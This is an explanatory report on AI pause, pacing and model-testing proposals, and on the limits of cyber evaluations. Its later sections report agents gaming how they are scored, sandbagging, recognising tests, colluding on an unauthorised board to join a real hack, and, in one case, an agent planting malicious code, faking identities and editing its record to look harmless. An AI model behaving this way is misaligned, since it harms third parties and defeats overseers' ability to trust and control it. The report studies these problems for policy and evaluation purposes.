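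The draft therefore restricts research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, into training spread across many locations, and into more efficient AI chips. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. Each state would punish violators, and American and Chinese officials could interview former AI researchers and keep track of where they worked. The paper compares these controls with the 1946 American law that made information about nuclear weapons secret by default.

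The restrictions on research burden ordinary freedoms the most, and the paper calls such restrictions "normally a bad idea". They are also hard to enforce. Large AI projects need many chips and staff, but the paper concedes that a few people with ordinary computers could pursue some other approaches to AI. If one of those approaches worked, the limits on chips would offer little protection.

Articles X to XII cover suspected violations, disputes and punishment. States would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. They could also request challenge inspections (short-notice visits to suspected sites) up to 20 times a year in each country. The Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the US or China could block one on its own territory, though their intelligence services would still watch each other. A state accused of a violation would have five days to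 explain itself.

If explanations, sanctions and other pressure failed, the draft would let members take "Protective Actions" against a state or group trying to build superintelligence, including cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on facilities. Members could also act against states outside the agreement, and would promise not to retaliate against one another for justified actions. Scher and colleagues believe an explicit threat would deter cheating. But a strike on a nuclear-armed country could start the kind of war the draft is meant to prevent, and a promise among members would not restrain a country outside the agreement.

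Article XIII gives the Technical Body power to test new models, so that it can lower the limits if smaller training runs start to produce dangerous systems. Article XIV lets the Council amend the agreement by consensus and requires a review every three years.

Under Article XV, the agreement has no end date. A state could leave after twelve months' notice, but first it would have to surrender or disable its larger groups of chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. It would still face Protective Actions if it then tried to build superintelligence. The paper acknowledges that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and that sanctions didn't stop its weapons programme.

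Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the pause's restrictions once researchers have a years-long record of solving AI control problems and experts agree that the methods work. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a single development project under global monitoring. Meeting these conditions could take decades. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they fear it would be too short.

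MIRI's *Summary* (2026) acknowledges that governments lack the political will to sign a binding pause treaty today, so it proposes smaller steps. The US and China would first jointly pledge not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then warn each other about major training runs. Next they would negotiate limits on training while jointly testing ways to check compliance, and finally turn those limits into a binding agreement.

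### ControlAI's plan and other versions

In *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's plan, Miotti, davekasten and Tolga (2024) assume that AI could cause human extinction and ask what response would solve that problem for at least 20 years. They propose an international treaty alongside immediate national laws, including licences for developers and a ban on AI that improves itself. Developers would have to justify the safety of their systems. ControlAI's later briefings for lawmakers add figures and definitions to the national laws.

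| | MIRI's draft agreement | ControlAI's plan and briefings |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Banned above 10²⁴ operations | Licence required above 10²⁵ |
| Other limits | Research into better general training methods and AI chips | AI that improves itself, copies itself without permission or escapes its environment |
| Who applies the rules at home | A national agency, with American and Chinese inspectors on site | A national regulator |
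| How long | Until the world can develop superintelligence safely | At least 20 years |

The licence threshold comes from ControlAI's briefing for American lawmakers, and the list of prohibited abilities comes from its briefing for other countries. The difference between a licence and a ban matters more than the difference between the numbers. ControlAI's licensing system would depend on a regulator's judgement, because a developer could train a large model after satisfying the regulator that it was safe. MIRI's limit depends mainly on counting operations, which is simpler but would also stop some harmless models. ControlAI's ban on dangerous abilities targets what people fear more directly, but someone would have to detect those abilities, probably by testing.

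An earlier proposal, *Taking control* (2023), which included a draft treaty by Miotti, would have allowed a single secure international laboratory to continue developing advanced AI above the proposal's highest limit. Such a laboratory would preserve some of the benefits of research, but the worst failure could still happen there. MIRI's draft has no such exception and accepts a project of this kind only as part of ending the pause.

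Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* gives an example of much looser limits in Appendix B. It would allow training runs of up to 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times MIRI's limit, and cap the speed at which anyone runs a model at 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly the full speed of 100,000 H100s. The US would pause first and threaten to resume if other countries refused to follow, which is one answer to the claim that nobody can stop alone.

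In his September 2026 statement, Aguirre asked for national measures that each country could adopt at once. He wanted licences that require companies to guarantee safety before development and again before release, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause serious harm, and a halt to recursive self-improvement. He also wanted countries to bar from their markets any company that could not meet basic safety requirements. FLI's 2026 position is therefore partly a pause and partly strict regulation, and a country could adopt most of it without a treaty.

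### Why advocates think testing is not enough

Pause advocates have three main reasons to doubt that government testing can replace a pause. Tests may give false reassurance, they may divert people and political attention from stronger measures, and no test result obliges anyone to stop.

False reassurance adds risk when a passed test leads people to take chances they would otherwise avoid. Suppose a minister thinks a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and the model passes a test that misses half of dangerous models and never fails a safe one. The minister should now put that chance at about 5%. The test can add risk if the minister treats 5% as zero and drops other precautions.

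Testing can do net harm if a pass makes people less cautious. Let *m* be the share of dangerous models that pass the test, and assume that governments stop every model that fails. Let *a* be the chance that a dangerous model causes a catastrophe when people stay cautious, and *b* the higher chance when a pass has made them relax. Testing increases the overall risk if *m* × *b* is greater than *a*. If the test misses half of dangerous models, testing does net harm only if the lost caution more than doubles the chance of catastrophe. If the test misses 80%, any increase above 25% is enough.

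The best-known results of 2026 have increased concern. AISI's letter led Burnham to call for an international accord, and the Zero Energy test led the National Cyber Security Centre to issue a more urgent warning. False reassurance is still a plausible danger, but the government does not comment on individual models under test, so outsiders cannot tell from the public record how often an unpublicised pass persuades a company or minister to relax.

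The worry about diverted talent looks small in comparison. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, while AISI has slightly more than 100. A pause would also need some of the same experts to work as inspectors. Competition for political attention may matter more. PauseAI complains that no AI safety summit has led to meaningful regulation, although this doesn't show that governments would have agreed to a pause if they had spent less time on testing.

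The most serious objection to evaluation bodies is that they come with no duty to stop. An evaluation body has to find evidence of danger and then persuade someone else to act. If the evidence is unclear, development continues. Under Aguirre's proposal, a company would have to show that its system was safe, so unclear evidence would stop development. Under MIRI's draft, the Technical Body could itself order a pause in a training run if its monitoring revealed worrying abilities. Pause advocates and evaluators can agree on a test's results and still disagree about what should happen when those results are inconclusive.

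Evaluators can reply that they do not certify models as safe. AISI called its Zero Energy result a minimum estimate and warned the government about the limits of current safety techniques. A minister or company that treats a pass as proof of safety is misreading it, and clearer reporting could make that mistake less likely. Parliament could also require a halt after certain results, which would give AISI's findings legal force without needing China's agreement.

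They can also point out that a pause would need people to test models. MIRI's own list of steps for governments to take now includes funding evaluations before and after release, setting thresholds that trigger safety measures, and creating a US government team to assess models. Since Scher and colleagues admit that no treaty is politically possible yet, weakening the evaluation bodies now would remove one source of protection without replacing it with a pause.

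This reply convincingly answers the charge that testing is useless or harmful in itself, but not the objection about timing. If a dangerous model must exist before a test can reveal the danger, then even with a law that halts training after a bad result, governments would still have to control every copy of the model and every chip that can run it. A late halt could still work if the company has kept the only copy secure, but probably not if the weights are already public or stolen.

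## Positions that combine the two or reject both

Many people want neither an institute that can only warn nor a treaty that halts training before anyone has found a danger. Their usual compromise is a trigger, a test result or event that the parties agree in advance will require a particular action, such as a halt. AI development would continue until then. Such a plan must settle who does the measuring, which results require which actions, and who has to obey.

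### A treaty with a conditional halt

The most direct combination of the two strategies is a conditional treaty. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose one that would have to include the US and China. For models above a compute limit, evaluation bodies would run tests periodically during training, with access to each model's internal workings as well as its answers. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and management. If the evaluation bodies judged a model's risk unacceptable, member states would have to make its developer pause.

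MIRI's draft would forbid training runs above its main limit, but Scholefield and colleagues would use a limit only to decide which models need testing. The evaluation bodies would set and revise that limit. In the earlier proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, regulation starts at anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. A dangerous model below the chosen limit could go untested.

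Scholefield and colleagues do not make clear whether an inconclusive test would stop the work, as it would under Aguirre's licences, or let it continue. They want the evaluation bodies to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but they also say that a pause follows if the bodies determine that it does. They accept that nobody yet knows how to make tests valid, reliable and comprehensive, so many results could be inconclusive.

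One remedy is to design tests that would leave ministers in little doubt. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, whose hypothetical example is a randomised trial of whether non-experts could create biological weapons. Such a trial would be persuasive but slow.

The evaluators would also belong to the states whose companies they might stop. The most intrusive tests require security clearance and access to company secrets, so an institute may be able to run them only on models from its own country, and members would have to accept one another's findings. China has no official national institute, though researchers have identified five Chinese organisations that together do similar work. The United States would have to trust one of those bodies to halt a Chinese company, and China would have to trust CAISSI, which is part of an administration that wants to win the AI race,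 to halt an American one.

### Developers who pause together

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), the governance researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett apply a similar idea to companies. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a developer finds one, it stops some of its research and notifies its competitors, which stop related work too. The companies then study the problem, add safeguards, and resume only when they have reached certain safety thresholds.

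Alaga and Schuett describe four versions. Depending on the version, companies stop because of public pressure, an agreement between developers, an agreement with a single auditor that tests everyone's models, or the law.

Under the scheme, participants all pause, so a company that reports a danger doesn't fall behind the others while it fixes the problem. But a bad result costs every participant money, so they all benefit from tests that find little. A shared auditor would weaken that incentive, which would remain if the companies ran their own tests. An agreement among competitors to pause may also break competition law, which Alaga and Schuett treat as a major obstacle. Companies outside the scheme, including foreign ones, could continue their work.

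### The pacing proposals of 2026

In 2026 the debate turned to "pacing", which means slowing the development of more capable AI without necessarily stopping it. Employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. A copy of the public list made on 28 July has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). According to Fortune (2026), the letter raised the need to verify a slowdown and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Because the signatories were asking for tools, they left open who would measure progress and what would trigger a slowdown.

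**The AI Futures plan.** About a week later, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggested some answers in *How to pace the US frontier*. The plan contains four options for American law. The group would introduce them roughly in order of difficulty, choosing only one of the two middle options.

| Option | What companies would have to do | Who would check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
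| Temporary pause | Stop improving frontier models, for example by using all their compute to serve customers | Auditors inside the companies | Companies could stockpile training data, and people would still find more efficient methods |
| Fixed shares of compute | Use perhaps 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that they publish | Auditors inside the companies | Most of the extra time comes early, when models are weaker and time is less valuable |
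| Older models only | Do AI research only with models that finished training about nine months earlier | Auditors who can recognise AI research | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Risk limit | Keep the estimated risk of an existential catastrophe below a set level | Several outside assessors, whose estimates the government would average | Companies would put pressure on the assessors, and a hostile government could punish a company it disliked |

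The group gives 1% a month as an example of a risk limit for each company. With three frontier companies at that limit, the total risk would be about 3% a month, or about 40% over 17 months (1 − 0.97¹⁷). This roughly matches the group's illustrative estimate that good regulation could cut the risk of an irreversible AI takeover from 75% to 40%. Over three years, the same monthly limit would bring the risk to about 67%, so a slowdown under this option helps only if the monthly risk falls as the period gets longer.

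Auditors would measure models' abilities, and the government would adjust the limits in response. The group is confident that aggressive pacing should begin at around the "Automated Coder" milestone, when a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether to start aggressive pacing now.

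The plan would initially bind only American companies. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted. MIRI's estimate for the nearest Chinese company is shorter, at six months, partly because the AI Futures Project thinks much of China's progress comes from distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The AI Futures Project accepts that domestic pacing could gain only about a year, and it wants an international agreement as early as possible.

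**Amodei's essays.** Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to slow AI down but rejects a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of powerful AI. He thinks researchers can learn enough from current models that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

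Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He acknowledged that some cooperation between companies would be legally difficult without government support, a problem Alaga and Schuett had identified three years earlier.

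In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined a law for American developers. The law would require testing by government agencies or organisations they license. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, it would also block the training or release of models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

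Amodei also wants developers to wait before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) puts the proposed wait at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic already waits 14 days. The AI Futures Project's best guess for a similar rule is nine months. The wait starts when a model is completed, regardless of test results. A 90-day wait would probably delay progress by less than 90 days, since researchers could keep working with older models.

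The voluntary version depends heavily on Anthropic's judgement. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company itself decides which research must wait and which safety work need not. It makes the same objection to Anthropic's six-week training delay, because outsiders never saw the original schedule. Embedded evaluators could address some of these objections. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six researchers from METR, an independent evaluation group, have had employee-like access to new Claude models since mid-October. But thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that companies are not giving evaluators everything they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

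China is a harder problem. Amodei wants to work with Beijing on safety while blocking its access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. These aims partly conflict, because China has less reason to sign an agreement that would keep it behind. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, calling the plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development".

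### Triggers that come too late or move

The biggest danger for all these plans is that the halt comes too late. Suppose governments want to stop development before models can carry out hacking tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every *T* months, and the halt begins *d* months after a model crosses the eight-hour threshold, models will by then be able to complete tasks that take a skilled person 8 × 2^(*d*/*T*) hours. The delay *d* includes waiting for the next test, analysing the results and making a decision.

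If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every five months, roughly AISI's figure for cyber tasks, and a pause takes effect six months after it is triggered, a trigger set at eight-hour tasks would stop development at about 18-hour tasks. To stop it at eight hours, governments would have to set the trigger at about three and a half hours, or about an hour and a half if the doubling time fell to two and a half months. They would have to set it lower still if tests underestimated what models can do.

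An effective trigger therefore has to activate while models still look fairly harmless, when a halt is hardest to defend politically. The AI Futures Project sees this danger in its own plan, because governments that wait for the Automated Coder milestone may change their minds, or models may pass more dangerous milestones before everyone agrees that this one has been reached.

Triggers can also change, and sometimes the people who set them say in advance that they might. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A company can also keep the same limit but change how it measures compliance. Experts disagree about whether a compute limit should count only a model's initial training or also the later work that improves it. A developer that left out the later work could build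 a stronger model under the same limit. A developer might also train a model to do badly on the relevant tests, although the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this. Even an unchanged compute limit allows stronger models as training methods improve, which is why MIRI's draft also restricts research.

Better rules could reduce these problems. A law could fix both the testing method and the threshold, stop companies from changing either one, and halt development automatically if a test is late or inconclusive. It could tighten the limit each year unless regulators decided otherwise. These rules would make the combined approach much stronger, but they would bring it closer to the pause that many of its supporters want to avoid.

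### The precedent of nuclear test bans

Scientists and governments have developed a measurement system before agreeing on a treaty that relied on it. In July and August 1958, experts from eight countries on both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how to detect nuclear tests. They concluded that a network of about 170 to 180 listening posts could detect explosions down to about five kilotons. Within months, data from American underground tests showed that explosions were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the experts had thought.

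The US then paid for a large programme of seismology, the study of vibrations that travel through the earth, and installed standard instruments at about 120 stations around the world. In 1963 the US, the UK and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect cheating from a distance. They left out underground tests partly because the Americans wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviets would accept no more than three.

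A 1974 treaty between the US and the Soviet Union limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. An international group of scientists began work on a global monitoring system in 1976, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 adopted one with more than 300 stations. Stations in this network recorded North Korea's first test in 2006, although the explosion was smaller than one kiloton.

This history offers some encouragement to supporters of the combined approach. Scientists from rival states improved their methods for decades without waiting for a full ban, and what they could detect affected what governments were willing to prohibit. The history also shows how a threshold can cause disputes. In the 1980s, American officials accused the Soviet Union of probably testing above the 150-kiloton threshold. Many seismologists replied that the government had overestimated the size of the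 explosions, because vibrations weaken less in the rock under the Soviet test site than in the rock under Nevada. In 1988 each country let the other measure an explosion at its own test site.

A seismometer can record an explosion in another country without anyone's permission, while AISI needs a company to hand over its model. An evaluator also has to judge whether an ability is dangerous, whereas a seismometer only has to show that an explosion happened. Counting chips and monitoring data centres would be closer to seismology than testing models is.

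The timing is also discouraging. The full ban came 38 years after the Geneva meeting and still hasn't entered into force because some required states haven't ratified it. Better detection also wasn't enough to bring governments to an agreement. The 1963 treaty followed the Cuban missile crisis and years of public alarm about radioactive fallout.

### Those who want neither a pause nor compulsory tests

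The White House, Nvidia and Meta support some safety measures but oppose giving anyone the power to halt development. President Trump answered Amodei's September essay with "whoever wins AI wins". His administration believes that a slowdown would help China and that the US is safer if it stays ahead. It still runs a voluntary process for measuring cyber abilities. In September 2026, Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies, including Nvidia and Meta. NDTV Profit reported that the companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord isn't legally enforceable.

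Nvidia makes most of the chips that frontier developers use, so it would lose sales under many versions of a pause. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in 2025 that the way to make AI safe is to develop it in the open, where more people can examine it. The company also opposed proposals to build remote "kill switches" into chips, arguing that hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. Nvidia's commercial interest doesn't make this concern wrong, and anyone designing a pause that depends on controlling chips would have to address it.

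*Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a Freedom Bunker article hostile to Amodei's plan, reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the AI companies to police themselves without a cartel. It quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who warns that rules for frontier developers could let established companies shut out competitors. He also objects that Amodei says little about how to control the officials who would have the power to stop AI.

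Some sceptics accept that the current arrangements are poor. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* describes a system that relies mostly on faith in the companies, but opposes mandatory standards for now because policymakers may not be able to design good ones. That concern is a reasonable objection to a badly written law, but a less persuasive one to compulsory access for testers, because testing could give policymakers the knowledge they lack.

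The main disagreement is about which mistake would be worse. The White House fears losing a technological lead, while Amodei and the AI Futures Project would give up part of that lead to improve safety. Self-regulation seems adequate if companies notice serious problems early and can afford to fix them. If a company doesn't notice, or decides that stopping would cost too much, nobody outside it has the authority to step in.

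### Resilience first

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject a pause for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society gradually, as electricity and the internet did, because organisations are slow to adopt new technology. They expect people to remain in control of advanced AI and do not think governments should base policy on the assumption that superintelligence is coming soon.

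Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing society to prevent, absorb and recover from harm. For example, governments could help organisations find and fix weaknesses in their software to protect against AI-assisted hacking. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that limiting who can build powerful AI would become harder as the cost of building it fell, and would concentrate power in a few companies whose failures could affect everyone.

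They also doubt that testing a model can show whether it is safe, because safety depends on how people use it. A request for a persuasive email, for example, does not show whether the user is a marketer or a criminal. But they support gathering evidence through research into risks, reporting of AI incidents and protection for whistleblowers. An institute like AISI could fit into this approach if it studied how people use AI as well as what models can do.

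Others combine resilience with stronger testing. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a policy framework in which OpenAI proposed both a stronger CAISSI and a national strategy for computing, biological defence and cybersecurity. The institute criticised OpenAI for presenting its proposals as a list when some could not work until governments had put others in place.

Resilience has an advantage over both a pause and model testing because it can protect people against AI systems that already exist, including those in countries that refuse to cooperate. A pause would give up large benefits for little extra safety if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will spread slowly and remain under human control. But if MIRI is right that a loss of control would be irreversible, better defences would be enough only if they worked the first time.

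## Can tests find the dangers that matter?

Treaties and laws that trigger a halt in development after a bad test result depend on good tests even more than AISI does, because governments will probably let development continue after a good result. Pause advocates doubt that a good result means much. How right they are depends on the danger, and the evidence from tests is much better for hacking than for loss of control.

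### Why a test shows only the least a model can do

Testers know that a model can do a task once it has completed it, but a failure shows only that the model failed with the tools, instructions and amount of computing it had in that test. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) therefore treats a demonstrated ability as a lower bound on what the model can do. Testers can also use a sample of tasks to predict how a model will do on others of the same kind, but it is less clear how well an ability shown in one setting carries over to another.

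Tests can also miss an ability by chance. With AISI's usual ten attempts per task, a model that succeeds one time in ten will fail every attempt about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). An attacker who made a hundred attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

Better elicitation raises the lower bound, and one way to improve it is to allow more test-time compute, the processing a model uses while it works on a task. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on simulated company networks with a budget of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI reported that the model kept making more progress with each increase in budget up to that limit. In later work it found that raising the limit changes how fast frontier models appear to improve. Two institutes with different budgets could therefore publish different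 trends for the same models.

In April, Mythos Preview also failed "Cooling Tower", a simulation involving the computers that run industrial equipment. The AI Security Institute (AISI) warned at the time that this didn't show the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office network it had to get through first. Within weeks, AISI reported that a newer version of the same model had solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, so the April failure wasn't reliable evidence that the model lacked this ability.

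Evaluators can partly correct for these problems. They can raise the budget in steps and see whether performance levels off, which would be some evidence that they were near the model's real limit, but Mythos Preview's performance had not levelled off. They can also ask developers for more time and deeper access, since outside testers often get little of either. Even then, they can never rule out a better method that nobody has tried.

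### Zero Energy

AISI's test of two OpenAI models in late 2026 is the most detailed public example of a government finding a dangerous ability. AISI's earlier simulated networks, which it calls "cyber ranges", lacked defensive software and contained weaknesses their builders had planted for the model to find. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026), Zero Energy had stronger security and no planted route.

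Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* describes how AISI built the range with SpecterOps, an American security company. The National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security. The fictional company's network had separate corporate, management and research sections, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that watched individual computers for attacks. The models started with a connection to the network but no login details, and AISI told them only to gain administrative control of the research section.

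| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, which also reports that an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The widely reported figures of about five hours and $50 describe GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Twelve successes out of twelve don't prove that the model always succeeds. A model with a 78% success rate would do the same about one time in twenty, though a 78% success rate would still let an attacker succeed on most attempts.

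Some of AISI's caveats suggest that the models are more capable than the results show, because better supporting software, a larger budget or a human partner might have helped them. Others mean that the network was easier to attack than a well-run real one. It had no human defenders, AISI had turned off one of the Windows security features for technical reasons, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. AISI can fairly treat the results as a minimum for the models' skill, but the results do not establish that the models could have solved the range as designed.

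Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre said the result is not proof that AI "can reliably compromise any hardened organization today", or evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Help Net Security reports that he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own.

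### Tests that wear out

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, but two did. When every run succeeds, testers can no longer use the success rate to tell whether the next model is stronger, so they have to compare time and cost instead.

AISI had already run into this problem with its shorter cyber tasks. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came close to 100% on them and did much better than AISI's trend line predicted. AISI could not tell whether the two models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

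The time it takes to build a test makes this worse. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would slightly more than double during the five months spent building a test like Zero Energy. For a test to still challenge the best model a year after it was finished, its tasks would have to be about twelve times as long as those the best models could complete when work began (2^(17/4.7) ≈ 12). Testers would have to design tasks that no current model could come near solving, and they couldn't use those models to check whether the tasks worked.

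METR has reached the same limit with a different measure. It estimates the length of the longest task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In May 2026 it put an early version of Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and said that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Longer tasks are expensive to add, because METR needs to know how long skilled people take to do them.

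Some harder tests are still difficult enough to measure further progress. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports how models performed on challenges involving real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top tier. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, which suggests that human experts can't always judge which challenges a model will find difficult.

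A saturated test can still show that a model has crossed a threshold. If governments had agreed to act when a model solved Zero Energy, they would have known to act in December 2026. But the test can no longer measure how far above the threshold a model is, or be used to clear its successor. Saturation therefore does less damage to a plan that halts development at a low threshold than to one that lets it continue until testers find something alarming.

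### Recognising, cheating and failing on purpose

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues measured it in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from tests and ordinary use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one test and one real conversation, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. The human comparison group scored 0.92.

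Agents can also find clues in the computer systems where testers run them. In April 2026 AISI reported that an AI agent inside one of its sealed test environments had identified the institute by name, identified one of its operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. AISI had taken steps to prevent this.

A model's ability to recognise tests matters most when testers want to know how it tends to behave. Suppose a model would take a harmful shortcut in 10% of real tasks but never does so when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. Testers would see the shortcut in only 2% of runs, so they would have a 36% chance of never seeing it in 50 runs, compared with about 0.5% if the model never recognised a test. These figures are invented, but the error can be large even when recognition is far from perfect.

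AISI also found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, usually by reaching the required result in a way the testers did not intend. Cheating can make a model look more skilled than it is, which can cause a false alarm or hide a weakness. A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. In an exercise published in December 2025, AISI tried ten ways of detecting models that researchers had made to underperform, and could not reliably tell them from honest ones. This shows that sandbagging would be hard to catch, but not that released models do it often.

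Test results that show a dangerous ability remain mostly reliable despite these problems. A model that lacks the skill to break into a network cannot fake doing so, provided the testers check how it got in. Test awareness and sandbagging mainly make reassuring results less trustworthy, and a government would rely on those results to let development continue.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, similarly found that performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. It also warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected.

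### When the test itself does harm

In July 2026 several tests caused the kind of incident they were meant to warn about. The worst was the Hugging Face hack, which began in one of OpenAI's internal cyber evaluations. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation scored them. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible.

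On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured evaluations going back to April. Johnson, a reporter at CyberScoop, describes an incident in a test environment run by Irregular, an outside contractor. Irregular told the AI company involved that it had added safeguards and that related incidents there had involved other laboratories.

The AI Security Institute had its own incident two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, while it was comparing two cyber ranges by running seven models on them. The models had internet access and ran without their developers' filters. The institute counted 19 actions that went beyond the task, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, though most of the actions came from one long sequence by a single agent.

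In that sequence, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created false identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept the code, and edited its earlier activity to look harmless when somebody challenged it. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and only because people were vigilant.

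AISI identified several causes. Nobody had told the agents what they must not do online, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where the instructions were correct. AISI could not say how far the agents believed they were in a fictional exercise, which makes the incident hard to interpret. An agent that thinks nothing is real may behave differently outside a test, but in this case an agent harassed real people, possibly believing those people were part of the exercise.

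The activity had begun on 25 July, three days before AISI noticed it. AISI had no system monitoring the evaluation itself, but its general security monitoring caught the activity. The institute stopped all related evaluations and, according to Pinsent Masons, disabled access to the tested models for all users later that day. It promised to monitor tests as they run, check that every task can be solved in the intended way, and require staff to justify internet access in each case. It also began to audit its past evaluations. By 1 October it had made some security changes and said that work remained. It ran Zero Energy without internet access.

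Cutting off internet access makes a test safer but less realistic, since a real attacker would have it. Evaluators will have to weigh safety against realism again as models improve, and AISI conceded that it had not revisited its earlier judgement quickly enough. Pause advocates can fairly argue that government laboratories add risk by running the strongest models with their safeguards off. Evaluators can answer that companies would run such models internally even if no institute existed, and that AISI published what went wrong. A pause would stop the models that testers have to contain from getting stronger, so precautions that worked one year would be more likely to work the next.

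### How testable each danger is

**Cyber ability** is the easiest of the main dangers to test. Testers can build a network, set a goal and check whether the model reached it. The main gap is between simulated and defended targets, and AISI plans to add stronger isolation to Zero Energy and to start models both inside and outside the network. Testers can also measure safeguards. In one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of inappropriate requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Fortune (2026). At the 91.5% rate, someone who made ten such requests would have about a 59% chance of getting at least one through, if each had an independent chance. Stricter refusals also block people trying to repair their own systems.

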